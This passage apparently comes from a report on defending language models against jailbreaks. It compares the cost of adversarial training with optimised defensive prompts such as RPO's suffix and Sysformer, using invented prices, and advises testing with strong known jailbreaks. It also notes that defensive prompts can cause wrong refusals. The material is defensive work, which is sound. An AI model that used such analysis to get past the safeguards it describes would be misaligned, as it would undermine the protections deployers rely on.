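A trained model costs no more per request than an untrained one, while a deployer pays for a prompt every time it sends it. Let *T* be the one-off cost of adversarial training, *S* the cost of searching for a prompt, *L* the prompt's length in tokens and *p* the price per token. The two routes cost the same after

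$$n=\frac{T-S}{L\,p}$$

requests. All the prices that follow are invented. Training costs $60,000 and the search $10,000. Input tokens cost $2 per million, or $0.20 per million with prompt caching, in which the provider stores its computations for text that opens many requests and doesn't repeat them.

| Defensive text | Cost per million requests | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 500-token prompt, no caching | $1,000 | 50 million requests |
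| 500-token prompt, cached | $100 | 500 million requests |
| RPO's 20-token suffix | $40 | 1.25 billion requests |

At a million requests a day, the 500-token prompt becomes more expensive than adversarial training after 50 days without caching, or 500 days with it. RPO's suffix takes more than three years to reach that point.

RPO's suffix is 25 times shorter than the long prompt but only 2.5 times cheaper when the long prompt is cached. Caching works only for text that is identical across requests from the first token onward. The suffix comes after the user's message, so the deployer pays full price for all 20 tokens.

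Sysformer rewrites the system prompt for every message, so the prompt cannot be cached between requests. For a deployer with a 5,000-token system prompt of product information, losing the cache would raise the prompt's cost from $1,000 to $10,000 per million requests. That $9,000 increase is nine times what the uncached defensive prompt adds.

The result also depends on how long a defence lasts. If a new model or attack makes both defences obsolete after 100 days, the deployer will have spent $60,000 on training, $110,000 on an uncached prompt including the search, or $20,000 on a cached one. In this example, the prompt is cheaper than training only if it is cached.

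Wrong refusals may cost the firm more than the tokens do. If the prompt causes one extra wrong refusal per thousand requests, and each loses the firm a dollar of business, that adds $1,000 per million requests, as much as the uncached tokens cost.

### Choosing a route

A system prompt suits a firm that rents its model, has to respond to new attacks within hours, or handles too few requests to recover the cost of training. The model must already be able to refuse harmful requests. The firm can check this quickly by running the strongest known jailbreaks with several very different system prompts in place. If the attacks work every time, searching for a better prompt is unlikely to help, and the firm would do better to change models or add a filter.

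Adversarial training suits a developer who releases the weights, because users can ignore a prompt published alongside them. It also suits a model such as Vicuna, whose refusals were weak before any such training, and a service with so many requests that even a short prompt becomes expensive. The developer should keep testing the model with new attacks after each round of training, since training against a fixed set of attacks has a poor record.

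Using both makes most sense for a company that controls the weights and runs the service. It should train first and search for the prompt afterwards, because retraining changes the model the prompt was optimised for. Some of the training conversations should have no defensive prompt, or the model may learn to refuse only when one is present. The company can then compare the trained model with and without the prompt, using new attacks and its customers' harmless requests. If the prompt doesn't measurably reduce the attacks' success rate, the company should leave it out, since it would still use tokens and might make the model refuse harmless requests.
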